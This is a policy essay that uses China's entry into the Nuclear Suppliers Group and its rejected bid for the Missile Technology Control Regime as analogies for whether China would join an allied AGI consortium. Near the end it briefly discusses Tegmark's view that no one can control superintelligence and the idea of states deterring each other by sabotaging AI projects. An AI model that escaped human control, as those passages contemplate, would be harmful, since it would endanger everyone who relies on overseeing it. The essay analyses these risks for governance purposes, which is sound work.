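Ackerman and Wolf disagreed about whether China's membership would be a favour to China or to the NSG. Ackerman treated the NSG as a club that could demand concessions in return for membership. Wolf treated it more like the restraint regime in the three-supplier example, whose members had reason to make joining easy. The administration followed Wolf's view.

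### Image

American pressure had produced much of China's earlier restraint, but the bargain over the 1985 agreement was six years old when China applied to the NSG. Something else must have contributed, and many writers point to China's wish for other governments to see it as a responsible power.

The best-documented case is the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which China signed in 1996. Gill and Medeiros describe a fight over it inside the government. The military and the weapons scientists said China was not technically ready to stop testing, since the other nuclear powers had tested far more. The foreign ministry argued that China's stature and image as a responsible great power were at stake. The leadership sided with the ministry, even though the treaty limited China's own weapons.

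China had reasons besides its image to stop nuclear testing. Japan had suspended grant aid to China over the tests. China had also carried out six tests in the 25 months before it stopped, more than twice its usual rate, and its new warheads may have been further along than Western analysts believed. It gave up testing when it had less need to test, much as it joined the NSG when it could keep its contract with Pakistan.

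Gill and Medeiros also connect the improvement in China's policy to its diplomatic effort after 1989 to end the isolation that followed the killings around Tiananmen Square. A year later Medeiros qualified this, arguing that the effort affected when China joined the NPT but had very little to do with whether it joined, because the Chinese debate about the treaty had begun well before 1989.

The evidence of China's motives for joining the NSG itself is mostly what Chinese officials said in public. China Daily's *China applies to join Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2004) reported that China's ambassador in Vienna, Zhang Yan, called membership a key step toward "a more active role in nuclear non-proliferation" when China applied. China Daily's *China joins nuclear group* (2004) reported that, when the group admitted China, a foreign ministry spokesman said this showed that the international community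 valued China's role and approved of its efforts. Such recognition is close to the definition of status in this argument. But most governments would say something similar on joining any respectable group, so the statements are weak evidence of motive.

China's position among the nuclear powers is somewhat better evidence. Lucas notes in *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group* that China was the last of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT to join the group. In mid-1996 it had likewise been the only country still testing nuclear weapons.

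The Belfer Center's *Prestige Matters*, a policy brief based on a 2010 journal article, concludes that China and Russia contribute more to global governance when they expect it to raise their prestige. Johnston, in *Social States*, studies China's part in security institutions from 1980 to 2000 and distinguishes three ways taking part can change a state's behaviour. The state may copy other members (mimicking), respond to their approval and disapproval (social influence), or come to agree with them (persuasion).

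Of mimicking, persuasion and social influence, only social influence works by rewarding a state with status. China's borrowed control list looks more like mimicking, and Medeiros's account of American diplomacy includes a good deal of persuasion. The period Johnston studies also ends while China was still refusing to join the NSG. China's concern for its image lasted through the 1990s, so it cannot by itself explain why China refused to join in 1995 but joined in 2004.

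### A say in the rules

Ackerman asked Wolf what China would get out of joining. Wolf said the most important thing would be its place in "the principal rule setter for international trade in nuclear technology". When Ackerman pressed him on China's goals, he said, "I cannot answer for China." His first answer is an informed guess by an official who wanted the application to succeed.

That guess is plausible, though, because China had been applying lists that other governments wrote, and membership would let it help write them and block changes it disliked. In 2004 the group was debating President Bush's proposals that members stop spreading the technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, and that they sell nuclear goods only to countries that accepted tougher IAEA inspections. The Arms Control Association reported that Argentina and Brazil had reservations about the inspection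 rule, while several members feared that the technology ban would widen the divide between nuclear haves and have-nots. On the day China was admitted, a Chinese vice-minister said that non-proliferation must not harm developing countries' right to peaceful nuclear energy.

But Bush made his proposals on 11 February 2004, sixteen days after China applied, so the dispute cannot have prompted the application, though it may have made a seat more valuable to China.

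China has used its voice since then. *China and Multilateral Export Control Mechanisms* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, credits China with prompting serious discussions about who may participate in the group, and says China promotes revisions to the guidelines and control lists. So the second premise, that the regimes gave status and a voice in return for joining, holds for the NSG. This does not show that China joined to get a voice.

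### Foreign reactors

Zaborsky thinks China had more than enough economic reason to join the NSG, and calls the desire for lucrative deals "a powerful motive". China planned to spend up to $35 billion over the following decade on 30 nuclear power reactors, and it was about to invite foreign bids. Senior State Department officials said they would continue to tie the 1985 agreement to China's export record and its NSG membership.

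The timing fits, since China applied just before the bidding. Reactor technology was also one of the main subjects of Vice President Cheney's talks in Beijing that April. Yuan lists China's need for advanced American technology among the reasons for its earlier policy changes.

Other facts count against this. By Zaborsky's own figures, the United States approved 20 licences for nuclear exports to China between August 1998 and June 2004, a period almost entirely before China joined. China could also buy technology from Russia, France and Canada, which were NSG members too, without joining the group itself. Membership was therefore not a condition of access, although it may have made American approval easier to get and harder to withdraw. Wolf denied that reactor sales had influenced Washington's decision to support China, but said that American sales would give the United States some influence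 over nuclear safety there.

### How much status and voice explain

By January 2004 China had most of the technology access that the earlier bargain could provide, and grandfathering had reduced what China would have to give up by joining. Membership itself could still add mainly recognition, a say in the rules and American goodwill. It is therefore reasonable to think that status and voice were much of the reason China took the final step. But they had to outweigh only a modest sacrifice, and they had not been enough in 1995, when the first Chashma reactor was at stake.

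The third premise, that status and voice drew China in, is therefore a plausible explanation for its application but a misleading one for its restraint in general. Before 2004 China had already promised, following a threat of sanctions, not to assist unsafeguarded facilities. It had also given up its sales to Iran in connection with the 1985 agreement and a better relationship with Washington.

China's motives are hard to separate. American approval was a large part of what made China look responsible, so wanting status and wanting good relations with the United States would have led to much the same behaviour. American officials also linked reactor exports to NSG membership, so China might have applied for purely commercial reasons and still talked about its responsibilities. China may also have become more afraid of proliferation, which Yuan puts first among the causes of its changing policy.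 Yuan's main example is North Korea, because a North Korean bomb might lead South Korea and Japan to build their own. A country with that fear needs less inducement to join a restraint regime.

Gill and Medeiros used interviews to reconstruct the debate inside China over the test ban. The evidence on China's NSG application is thinner. It consists mostly of public statements and the testimony of an American who declined to speak for China, and is not enough to show which motive was decisive.

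The history weakens one step in the argument about an AGI consortium, the claim that status and voice are the incentive a capability pool would lack. In the nuclear case, the United States won its larger concession partly by releasing technology it had withheld for twelve years. A capability pool could also offer technology, if its members were willing to share it.

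## The missile regime: an offer refused and an application turned down

In March 1998 the United States offered to support China's admission to the MTCR and to give China's rocket industry more business, but China refused. The refusal is evidence that voice and access are not always enough to draw a rival in. China applied to join in 2004, but the members doubted that it would follow the rules and could not agree to admit it.

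Joining would also have required China to give up more than joining the NSG did. The NSG's main new condition affected one important customer, Pakistan, which China kept. Zaborsky lists Pakistan, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria among the buyers of Chinese missiles, components and technology.

### Sanctions and promises, 1991 to 1994

The dispute began with the M-11, a Chinese short-range ballistic missile. Gordon Oehler, the former top American intelligence officer for nonproliferation, told a Senate hearing in June 1998 (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Chinese Missile Proliferation* (1998)) that in 1990 American intelligence detected the transfer of a training M-11 and its launch vehicle to Pakistan, a sign that working missiles would follow.

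In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese aerospace companies. One of them, China Great Wall Industry Corporation, also launched foreign satellites on China's Long March rockets. According to Kan (1998), in *China*, a chronology written for Congress, the sanctions blocked exports to China of missile technology, fast computers, and American satellites for launch. China Great Wall could therefore lose its American customers because of missile sales to Pakistan.

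China responded with a vague public statement that it intended to abide by the MTCR, then promised to do so in a secret letter. The United States waived the sanctions in March 1992. That November, according to Oehler, China delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan. Kan notes that the delivery may have been retaliation for President Bush's decision in September to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan.

In August 1993, the Clinton administration imposed new sanctions on 11 Chinese companies and agencies. It cited M-11 missile equipment rather than complete missiles, which would have required heavier penalties. American satellite makers lobbied against the sanctions, and in January 1994 the administration exempted commercial communications satellites from them.

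China had argued that the M-11 was outside the MTCR's limits because its advertised range was 280 kilometres. American experts had answered that it could reach 300 kilometres with a slightly lighter payload. That October, China agreed not to export any ground-to-ground missile "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, whatever its advertised range, and the United States waived the sanctions in return.

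American officials told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that this ban went further than the MTCR, which allows rare exceptions. The administration had also wanted China to accept the rest of the regime's rules, including those on components and technology, but China did not. Oehler testified that China had transferred no complete missiles covered by the MTCR since late 1992. It had instead sold components and production technology, which are easier to hide and may do more lasting damage because they help the buyer make its own missiles.

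China thus gave up its most conspicuous missile sales to end American sanctions, without joining the missile regime. The 1994 joint statement mentioned eventual Chinese membership as an aim, but neither settlement gave China any say in the regime.

### The offer of March 1998

Gary Samore, the senior official for nonproliferation at the National Security Council, set out a larger bargain in a secret memo on 12 March 1998. The Washington Times printed it on 23 March, the day American officials began talks in Beijing. *U.S. Renews Effort to Bring China into Missile Control Regime* (Diamond, 1998) lists the terms.

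The United States offered to support China's admission to the MTCR, conclude an agreement on scientific cooperation in space, let China launch more American satellites, and issue a blanket waiver for those launches. Sanctions dating from the Tiananmen killings still required the president to approve each satellite project separately.

In return, China would set up effective controls on missile technology, including a catch-all rule for unlisted goods. It would stop exporting anything on the MTCR's list to countries outside the regime. It would also end all cooperation with Iran's ground-to-ground missile programmes, even on missiles too small for the MTCR to cover.

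The terms American officials presented may have differed a little. The State Department denied giving China a draft space agreement, though John Holum, the acting under secretary who led the talks, confirmed that he had discussed the launch quota. American support would not have guaranteed admission, because the other 28 members would also have had to agree.

China refused the offer. An unnamed American official in *House Seeks to Limit Space Cooperation with China* (Diamond, 1998) says this was because the missile trade still had political value for China and because China had long objected to suppliers' cartels like the MTCR. Chinese officials also complained that the United States sold ballistic missiles and long-range fighter-bombers to whichever countries it liked, but described similar Chinese sales as proliferation.

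This is a secondhand account from the other side of the negotiation, but it fits what else is known. Oehler told the Senate that China regarded Pakistan as a counterweight to India and had withheld few weapons from it. The complaint about American arms sales is also consistent with the possible link in 1992 between the M-11s and the F-16s.

Membership would have only partly met the objection to cartels. China could have blocked new rules it disliked, but the MTCR would still have been a group of suppliers, now including China, that decided what everyone else could buy.

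The commercial part of the offer was also less attractive than it looked, because China's outside option (what it could get without joining) already included much of it. A 1995 agreement allowed China to launch up to 11 new satellites into geostationary orbit over seven years. A launch could be worth between $40 million and $100 million, which put the value of that quota at roughly $440 million to $1.1 billion. By early 1998 Presidents Bush and Clinton had issued 13 waivers covering 20 satellite projects. Four days after Samore's memo, the American satellite maker Loral signed up for five more Chinese launches.

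China also had reason to doubt that the administration could deliver what it had offered. On 4 April the New York Times reported a criminal investigation into whether Loral and another company, Hughes, had helped China improve its missiles while studying a failed launch. In May the House of Representatives voted 364 to 54 to ban exports of American satellites to China. China may have refused before these events, in which case they could not have influenced its decision.

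Membership might also have given China legal protection. Gary Milhollin, the critic of China's NSG membership, argued against inviting it into the MTCR. He told the Senate that once China joined, American missile sanctions would no longer apply to its aerospace companies, even if they sold complete missiles to Iran. Zaborsky, however, describes the law as still allowing certain sanctions on companies in member states. If Milhollin was right, China refused an American offer that included some immunity from sanctions as well as a voice in the regime and business.

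Five months earlier, China had given up new nuclear sales to Iran in the bargain that activated the 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement. The missile offer was similar in structure but would have required China to concede more, since it also covered missile aid to Pakistan. In return, China would have gained more of a trade that was already open to it, rather than access to a closed one as in the nuclear bargain.

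### What China accepted in 2000

China softened its position slightly at the June 1998 summit, where President Jiang agreed to "actively study joining" the MTCR. But Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* reports a warning from Bates Gill, a China specialist, that there was more disagreement inside China than was apparent.

Relations then worsened, partly over American plans for missile defence in East Asia. Early in 1999 an unnamed senior Chinese official told the Financial Times that such defences would be inconsistent with the MTCR and would entitle China to stop following the regime's rules. The Arms Control Association's *China Warns U.S. on East Asian Missile Defense Cooperation* reports this threat and the US administration's decision in February 1999 to block a $450 million satellite sale to a Chinese consortium with strong military ties. A year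 later the administration stopped processing applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets.

In November 2000 the two governments reached a narrower deal. The table compares it with the 1998 offer, based on *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Diamond, Scoblic, 2000) and *State Department Statement on China's Missile Policy* (U.S. State Department, 2000).

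| | Offer of March 1998, refused | Deal of November 2000, accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | American support for China's admission | Not included |
| Export controls | Effective controls with a catch-all rule | A published control list, with "special scrutiny" of unlisted items |
| Restraint on sales | No MTCR-controlled exports to non-members, and no missile cooperation of any kind with Iran | No help to any country with missiles able to carry nuclear weapons |
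| Satellite launches | A blanket waiver and a larger quota | Licensing to resume, with talks on extending the 1995 agreement |
| Sanctions | No waiver for past missile transfers | A waiver for past transfers to Pakistan and Iran |

The deal did not include MTCR membership, and China did not ask for it. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Zhang Yuanyuan, said that Beijing saw no "rush" to join and pointed out that others had drawn up the regime without China. American officials still hoped that China would join eventually, but they were willing to reward restraint without membership.

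Launch licences may have been a stronger inducement in 2000 because the United States was by then withholding them. The administration was also about to impose sanctions for a pattern of Chinese missile transfers that an official called intolerable, which the deal prevented. Congress had just granted China permanent normal trade relations, while some senators wanted a law that would require more sanctions. The two bargains differed in so many ways that it is unclear which difference mattered most to China.

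The deal soon stalled. The United States imposed new missile sanctions in September 2001, and Zaborsky writes that these nullified the promise on launches. At talks in Beijing that October, China would not give authoritative assurances that it was carrying out its side of the deal, according to the Arms Control Association (2001). By early 2002, the Arms Control Association reported, the United States was waiting for the promised export controls, and China insisted that the United States first resume licensing launches.

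China moved first, publishing its missile export regulations and control list on 25 August 2002, two months before a summit between Presidents Bush and Jiang. Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, describes the list as modelled on the MTCR's. China had put most of the regime's written rules into its own law, but it was not a member and the American launches had not resumed.

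### What China hoped to gain in 2004

The regulations made membership look less burdensome, at least on paper. The MTCR's Polish chairman, Mariusz Handzlik, invited China to take part, and in September 2003 China replied that it was ready to consider applying. The following February, 35 diplomats and experts from 15 member countries met a Chinese delegation in Paris. The MTCR (2004) reported that they compared China's export law with the regime's control list. A second round of talks, in Beijing, dealt with enforcement. China formally applied in September 2004, according to the government's *Full text of White Paper on Arms Control* (China Daily, 2005), though another account gives July.

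Zaborsky thought the most obvious attractions for China were new technology and space projects closed to outsiders. China would want to resume launching American satellites. It might also seek a part in the International Space Station, a $95 billion project of 16 countries. In October 2003 China had become the third country to launch a person into orbit, but American officials said its technology was "not mature". Zaborsky suspected that their real concern was the military use of China's space programme. (China later built a space station of its own, which "Rivals left outside earlier technology pools, and China's response to Pax Silica" discusses.)

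A bargain might have covered more than space. China wanted the United States to treat it as a full market economy, which would have helped Chinese exporters defend themselves against charges of selling below cost. An analyst judged that China could hope for these concessions, but China is not known to have demanded them. China probably also cared about status. Rediff's *China ready to join MTCR to control missile proliferation* (2004) described China's bid as an effort to present itself as a responsible missile power.

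The argument's third premise plausibly explains why China applied to join the MTCR. It explains little of China's restraint, because China had stopped selling complete missiles and adopted most of the regime's rules before it applied.

### Unequal treatment inside the regime

Zaborsky warned that China might get less from membership than it expected. In his account, the United States tended to trust some MTCR members less than others and to share less technology with them. Brazil had joined hoping to modernize its failure-prone space programme with technology unavailable to outsiders, but American policy was to press Brazil to curb its work on space launchers.

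Russia and Ukraine fared better, but they also ran into difficulties. Companies from both countries worked with Boeing and a Norwegian firm in Sea Launch, which launched rockets from a converted oil rig in the Pacific. In 1998 the State Department suspended the project for a couple of months. It also fined Boeing $10 million for allegedly breaking export rules in transferring technology to its Russian and Ukrainian partners.

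Brazil's case is stronger evidence of unequal treatment than Sea Launch, which went ahead. Boeing's fine shows mainly that membership did not exempt a country from American export controls. But both cases would have given China reason to discount promises of access. Any technology China received would still have depended on a separate American decision, which a later president or Congress could reverse. The promise of launches made in 2000 had already lapsed in less than a year.

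### Why the members did not agree

The MTCR's 34 members met in Seoul from 6 to 8 October 2004 but did not reach the consensus needed to invite China. An American official told the Arms Control Association that the members were concerned about China's export controls and behaviour, and said, "They're not there yet" (*Missile Regime Puts Off China*, 2004). The members also did not invite ten other countries that hoped to join, including Romania and Kazakhstan, so they did not single China out.

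In the weeks before the meeting, the United States imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies and accused one of them, Xinshidai, of missile proliferation. China rejected the accusations. The United States was thus China's main accuser and also had a vote that could keep China out.

The members met again in Madrid in September 2005 and decided not to take up the application. Anupam Srivastava, a specialist on export controls, interviewed American and British officials about the decision for the Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls*. The officials said that Russia and the United Kingdom were more willing than the United States to acknowledge China's progress. This did not necessarily mean that the two countries supported admission, and there was wide agreement that China still had to do much more to block sensitive exports.

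The problem was now how China applied its laws. Srivastava calls its control list virtually identical to the MTCR's, but found that officials interpreted it narrowly when deciding whether a dual-use item might help a missile programme, especially in countries such as Iran. China relied mainly on foreign intelligence to discover illegal deals.

Zaborsky reported in SpaceNews after the Madrid meeting that only seven people at China's commerce ministry licensed all the country's dual-use exports related to weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems. In 2004 China announced for the first time that it had punished two companies for breaking export rules, but it named neither. Between January 2001 and April 2005 the State Department sanctioned foreign companies 115 times for irresponsible exports, and 80 of those sanctions were against Chinese companies. The sanctions figures reflect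 American judgments and priorities as well as Chinese conduct, but they help explain why Washington was the harder government to persuade.

American officials also worried about what China might learn as a member. Zaborsky expected membership to bring exchanges of sensitive information and easier transfers of rocket technology. Technology for launching satellites could then end up in China's intercontinental missiles. In 1998 the CIA had compared satellite launchers with missiles in 11 categories of technology for a Senate subcommittee. Six categories were the same, including engines and propellants, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles.

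In the three-supplier example, the members of a restraint regime gain when the last supplier joins, even if it is a strategic rival. The example leaves out two reasons MTCR members were reluctant to admit China. They did not trust China to keep its promises of restraint, and some thought membership would strengthen China's missile force. The second worry is typical of a capability pool. The prospect of easier technology transfers made the MTCR look partly like such a pool to the country with the most technology to share.

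The members also had less to gain from admitting China than they would have had in 1998, because it had already promised to follow most of their rules. They still lacked enforcement of those promises. Zaborsky argued that admission would improve enforcement by exposing China to the regime's pressure, and noted that the NSG's members had found China cooperative in its first sixteen months in that group. The majority evidently wanted to see enforcement improve before admitting China.

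### China's position since

China has kept up contacts with the MTCR but has shown less interest in joining. *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2011), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the regime has played a "certain positive role" in preventing proliferation and acknowledges that China borrowed from the regime's guidelines and control list. It mentions continuing dialogue but not China's 2004 application.

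China's latest white paper on the subject, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), is more critical. It agrees with many developing countries that universal, negotiated and nondiscriminatory agreements are the best way to prevent proliferation. On that basis, China maintains "contacts" with the MTCR and urges it to stay technical and not to interfere with peaceful uses or normal trade. The paper also accuses a few countries of using nonproliferation as a pretext to restrict developing countries' access to technology.

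This is close to the objection to suppliers' cartels that China reportedly raised in 1998. China set that objection aside when it applied to join in 2004, so the objection was evidently not an absolute bar. China may have returned to it because the members turned down its application, or because American controls on technology exports to China have since become much broader.

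## What an allied AGI consortium would leave a rival to gain

If the United States and its allies built AGI together, China would probably want access to the technology more than it ever wanted a seat in a supplier regime. But the members would have less reason to let China in, and China would have good grounds to doubt any promise to share the technology later. The argument's fifth premise, that the incentive to join is gone, therefore misidentifies the main obstacle. China might still refuse an offer, because its own models are only months behind and the existing proposals would give it little say.

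### What the advocates would pool

Belfield's US-led partnership would pool money, chips, researchers and trained models. Governments and companies would commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips, build a large computing cluster in the United States, and train a model on it as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would do the same with each new generation of chips, roughly every one or two years. American security agencies would guard the site.

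People in member countries could send requests to the trained model over a network while its weights, the numbers that make up the model, stayed at the cluster. Alternatively, the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country, much as a central enrichment plant ships fuel to nuclear power stations. Belfield suggests that chipmakers might eventually sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it. Private developers would then have to join or work on smaller models.

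China would stay outside the consortium. The plan's last phase is "agreements with adversaries", but Belfield means something like arms control. Belfield thinks admitting an adversary would carry too high a risk of espionage and theft. Existing limits on China's access to advanced chips would continue and tighten.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes another plan in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A coalition of democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among its members and deny them to adversaries. The members would also coordinate their rules on AI risks, help defend one another, and spread the economic benefits, for example by harmonizing how they approve new medicines. Each government would keep full authority over its own affairs.

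| | Belfield's partnership | Amodei's coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Governments and companies share the cost of each cluster | No common fund proposed |
| Chips | Members buy them jointly for the cluster | Members trade them freely and deny them to adversaries |
| Talent | Allied researchers contribute, especially from Britain and Canada | No joint laboratory proposed, though members cooperate on defence research |
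| Model weights | Stay at the cluster or go to licensed bodies in member countries | No sharing proposed |
| China | Outside, with possible arms-control agreements | Outside unless it meets the coalition's standards |

Amodei's coalition pools the inputs to AGI, while companies would presumably keep building the models. The coalition is also more open than Belfield's partnership. It would begin with democracies, then welcome less like-minded countries that met its standards, and ideally take in the whole world. Meanwhile, members would try to make staying outside steadily less attractive.

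The argument's fourth premise, that consortium members accept no restraint comparable to a supplier regime's, is only partly true of these plans. Both need allied companies to give up sales of chips and equipment to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of American policy, puts the cost of the disruption to the chip industry so far at hundreds of billions of dollars. But this restraint harms China, which is the customer here and not a competing supplier.

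### How much China would want to be inside

China lost little by staying out of supplier regimes. It turned down the NSG in 1995 and went on building Pakistan's reactor, and it has never belonged to the MTCR but launches its own astronauts. It would lose far more by being excluded from AGI if the technology is as powerful as its developers expect. Amodei thinks AGI is likely to be the main source of any country's military and economic power, and compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

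Chinese companies already go to great lengths to get advanced chips, which a coalition would control. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for tighter export controls, gives several examples. American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers with advanced chips to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. The controls don't prevent this because they cover the sale of chips but not their remote use. An executive at a Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying such chips to China "huge, really huge".

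But a country can want the chips without wanting to be a member. In Belfield's plan, the cluster would be on American soil and Washington would make the final decisions. Even allies would probably have no formal vote, though they could raise concerns or leave. As a member, China would rely for its most important technology on its main rival, which could cut off access at any time.

Amodei's coalition would require members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home, a condition that neither supplier regime set. Anthropic accuses China's government of using AI to censor speech and repress dissidents, so by Anthropic's account China could join only by changing how it governs. Beijing might well regard that as a threat to the Communist Party's rule.

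China would have more reason to want AGI technology than it had to want anything the NSG or the MTCR controlled, but membership would give it less say. When it joined the NSG, it got an equal place in a group that decides by consensus, and neither AGI plan offers a newcomer anything similar.

### How close China is without joining

The best public evidence on China's outside option comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days such models took to match scores that proprietary models had reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

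The Chinese model had looked even closer when it came out in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 55, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

Other measures show a larger gap. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison using 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are not public. If Kimi K3.1 Pro also lags further on non-public tests, the three-month estimate is too low.

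None of these figures directly compares the two countries' best systems. Developers can hold models back, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Anthropic says Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models proprietary. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the public one.

Two countries with equally good models could get very different amounts of work from them if one has more chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another study it cites estimates that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, enough to run roughly 11 times as many copies of an equally demanding model. China's outside option is therefore weaker than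 a lag of 93 days suggests.

Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could extend their lead to 12–24 months if they acted soon. It competes with Chinese developers and would profit from the policies it recommends. Its forecast assumes that tighter enforcement would close the large gaps left by earlier controls.

### What distillation contributes

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which a developer collects by sending that model a very large number of requests. This can be much cheaper than working out independently how to produce such answers. Anthropic says Chinese companies do it through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and names distillation, along with talent and gaps in the chip controls, as a reason they have stayed close behind.

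How much it contributes is hard to establish. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, although it also quotes Chinese sources, among them a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that saves companies from investing in their own data. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a review of the July 2026 model that preceded K3.1 Pro, instead credits Moonshot with good work on data, algorithms, architecture and training environments, using far fewer resources than its American competitors. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score also counts against distillation as the whole explanation, since it beat several of the models it might have learned from. (A developer can combine lessons from more than one model, so this isn't decisive.)

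An AGI consortium could reduce whatever Chinese developers now gain from distillation. They can distill only models they can query, which would exclude any model the members kept to themselves. If licensed companies sold access to the public, as Belfield's plan allows, some copying would probably continue. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that in September 2025 the company had barred firms majority-owned by China-based entities, wherever in the world those firms were. Eight months after the ban, Anthropic was still asking the government for help against distillation.

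These leaks also give members more reason to admit an outsider. Anthropic wants to close the leaks before negotiating. If that worked, China would have more reason to join, but the members would have less reason to admit it.

### Why the members would hesitate

A lead over China is worth less once China shares it, and the advocates give great weight to relative gains. If AI will decide which country is militarily stronger, as Amodei expects, a member that helps China catch up gives away the lead it most wants to keep.

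In return, China could offer the world-class talent, cheap and abundant energy, and plentiful data that Anthropic credits it with. But Belfield expects allies to supply talent and cheap power, so much of this would duplicate what the members already had.

No ally can provide China's own restraint. If China agreed to stop its most advanced training runs, the consortium's members would worry less about being overtaken and face less pressure to hurry. They could reward this restraint without admitting China to the project, much as the United States rewarded Chinese missile restraint in 2000 without offering China membership in the Missile Technology Control Regime.

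The members might also be happy to sell to China. They could earn money by selling it new medicines or access to a limited model, without handing over weights. China could gain a great deal, but it would have no say in how the consortium developed its models and no protection if the members stopped selling.

### A promise to share later

Amodei and Anthropic want the democracies to secure their lead before bargaining with China. Anthropic expects a commanding lead to give Washington "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance and trade. The Cairo Review quotes the hope that isolated adversaries will eventually be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". But the consortium's members would have to keep any such bargain when they least needed China's cooperation, and no court could force them to.

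Suppose full access to the consortium's systems would be worth 100 to China, and the systems it could build alone would be worth 80. The members ask China to stop its advanced training now in return for access later. China gets 100 if they keep the promise and nothing if they break it, so it should accept only if it thinks they are more than 80 percent likely to keep it. An offer of partial access worth 70 would not be enough, even if China were certain to receive it.

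Now let the lead grow until China's own systems are worth only 30. It would then need to believe only that the promise was more than 30 percent likely to hold, which helps the advocates' case. But a halt by a rival that far behind is also worth less to the members, so they would lose less by breaking their word, and China should trust them less. (The numbers are invented, and they ignore the possibility that China could restart its programme after a broken promise.)

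China has historical reasons for doubt. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. A rival would have to expect worse treatment than these allies received. China also saw an American promise in 2000 to resume satellite launches lapse within a year.

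On 12 June 2026, a day after Amodei published the essay on the coalition, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The order shows that Washington can cut off access to an American model at short notice, even when its developer favours wide access among allies.

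A coalition that wants to grow has some reason to keep its promises, since cheating one newcomer would discourage the next. This protects a small country that joins early more than it protects China, because by the time China joined, the members might have no one left they badly needed to attract.

### Tegmark's objection to the race

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, rejects the assumption that AGI is a prize. In November 2024, an American congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) answered that this would be "a suicide race" because, he argued, nobody knows how to control such a system. In a 2026 interview for Democracy Now!, *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he said that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose and take the rest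 of the world with them.

If Tegmark is right, a share in the consortium's most powerful system has no value, and China's incentive to join disappears for a reason the five premises don't mention. Restraint would also be easier to obtain than in the supplier regimes, where a government that refuses a missile sale gives up money, because a government protects itself when it stops its own companies from building something uncontrollable. Euronews (2024) reported Tegmark's hope that China and the United States would each impose safety standards for their own purposes. In the 2026 interview, Tegmark said that the Chinese government likes to be in control and would never tolerate a company building something that could overthrow it.

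That may describe what Beijing wants but be too optimistic about what it would do. Officials might not recognize a dangerous system in time, or might believe their own engineers could control it. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes how both governments may understand that the technology is unsafe but still fear an accident less than the other side getting it first. Each would then have a reason to launch an unfinished system.

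Amodei accepts that AI could be extremely dangerous but disagrees about what should happen now. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that much stronger action would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough knowledge of that danger to write rules that would help. The June 2026 essay goes further, calling for compulsory testing of the most powerful models and for government power to block their release. It also says that tougher measures may become necessary later.

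Advocates of an allied plan also argue that a lead would make development safer. Belfield thinks a partnership far ahead of its rivals could take time to test its systems properly, and that several governments watching one project would be less likely to make a reckless decision. Anthropic likewise warns that close competition pushes companies to release models sooner and governments to put off regulation.

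This reply depends on the size of the lead and on what the leader does with it. A lead of about three months would not give the members much time for testing. A lead of two years might, but they would first have to speed up their own work or slow China's, and China would have strong reason to hurry in the meantime. More time also might not solve the problem of control, which is Tegmark's main concern.

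### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that a state bidding for sole control of the most advanced AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. That expectation could deter every state from trying, somewhat as fear of retaliation deters nuclear attack. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, examines whether such a standoff could last. For it to last, the main projects in each country need enough security to keep terrorists out, but not so much that rival governments can't monitor and sabotage them. The team calls the arrangement's stability ambiguous and rates the risk of war as high.

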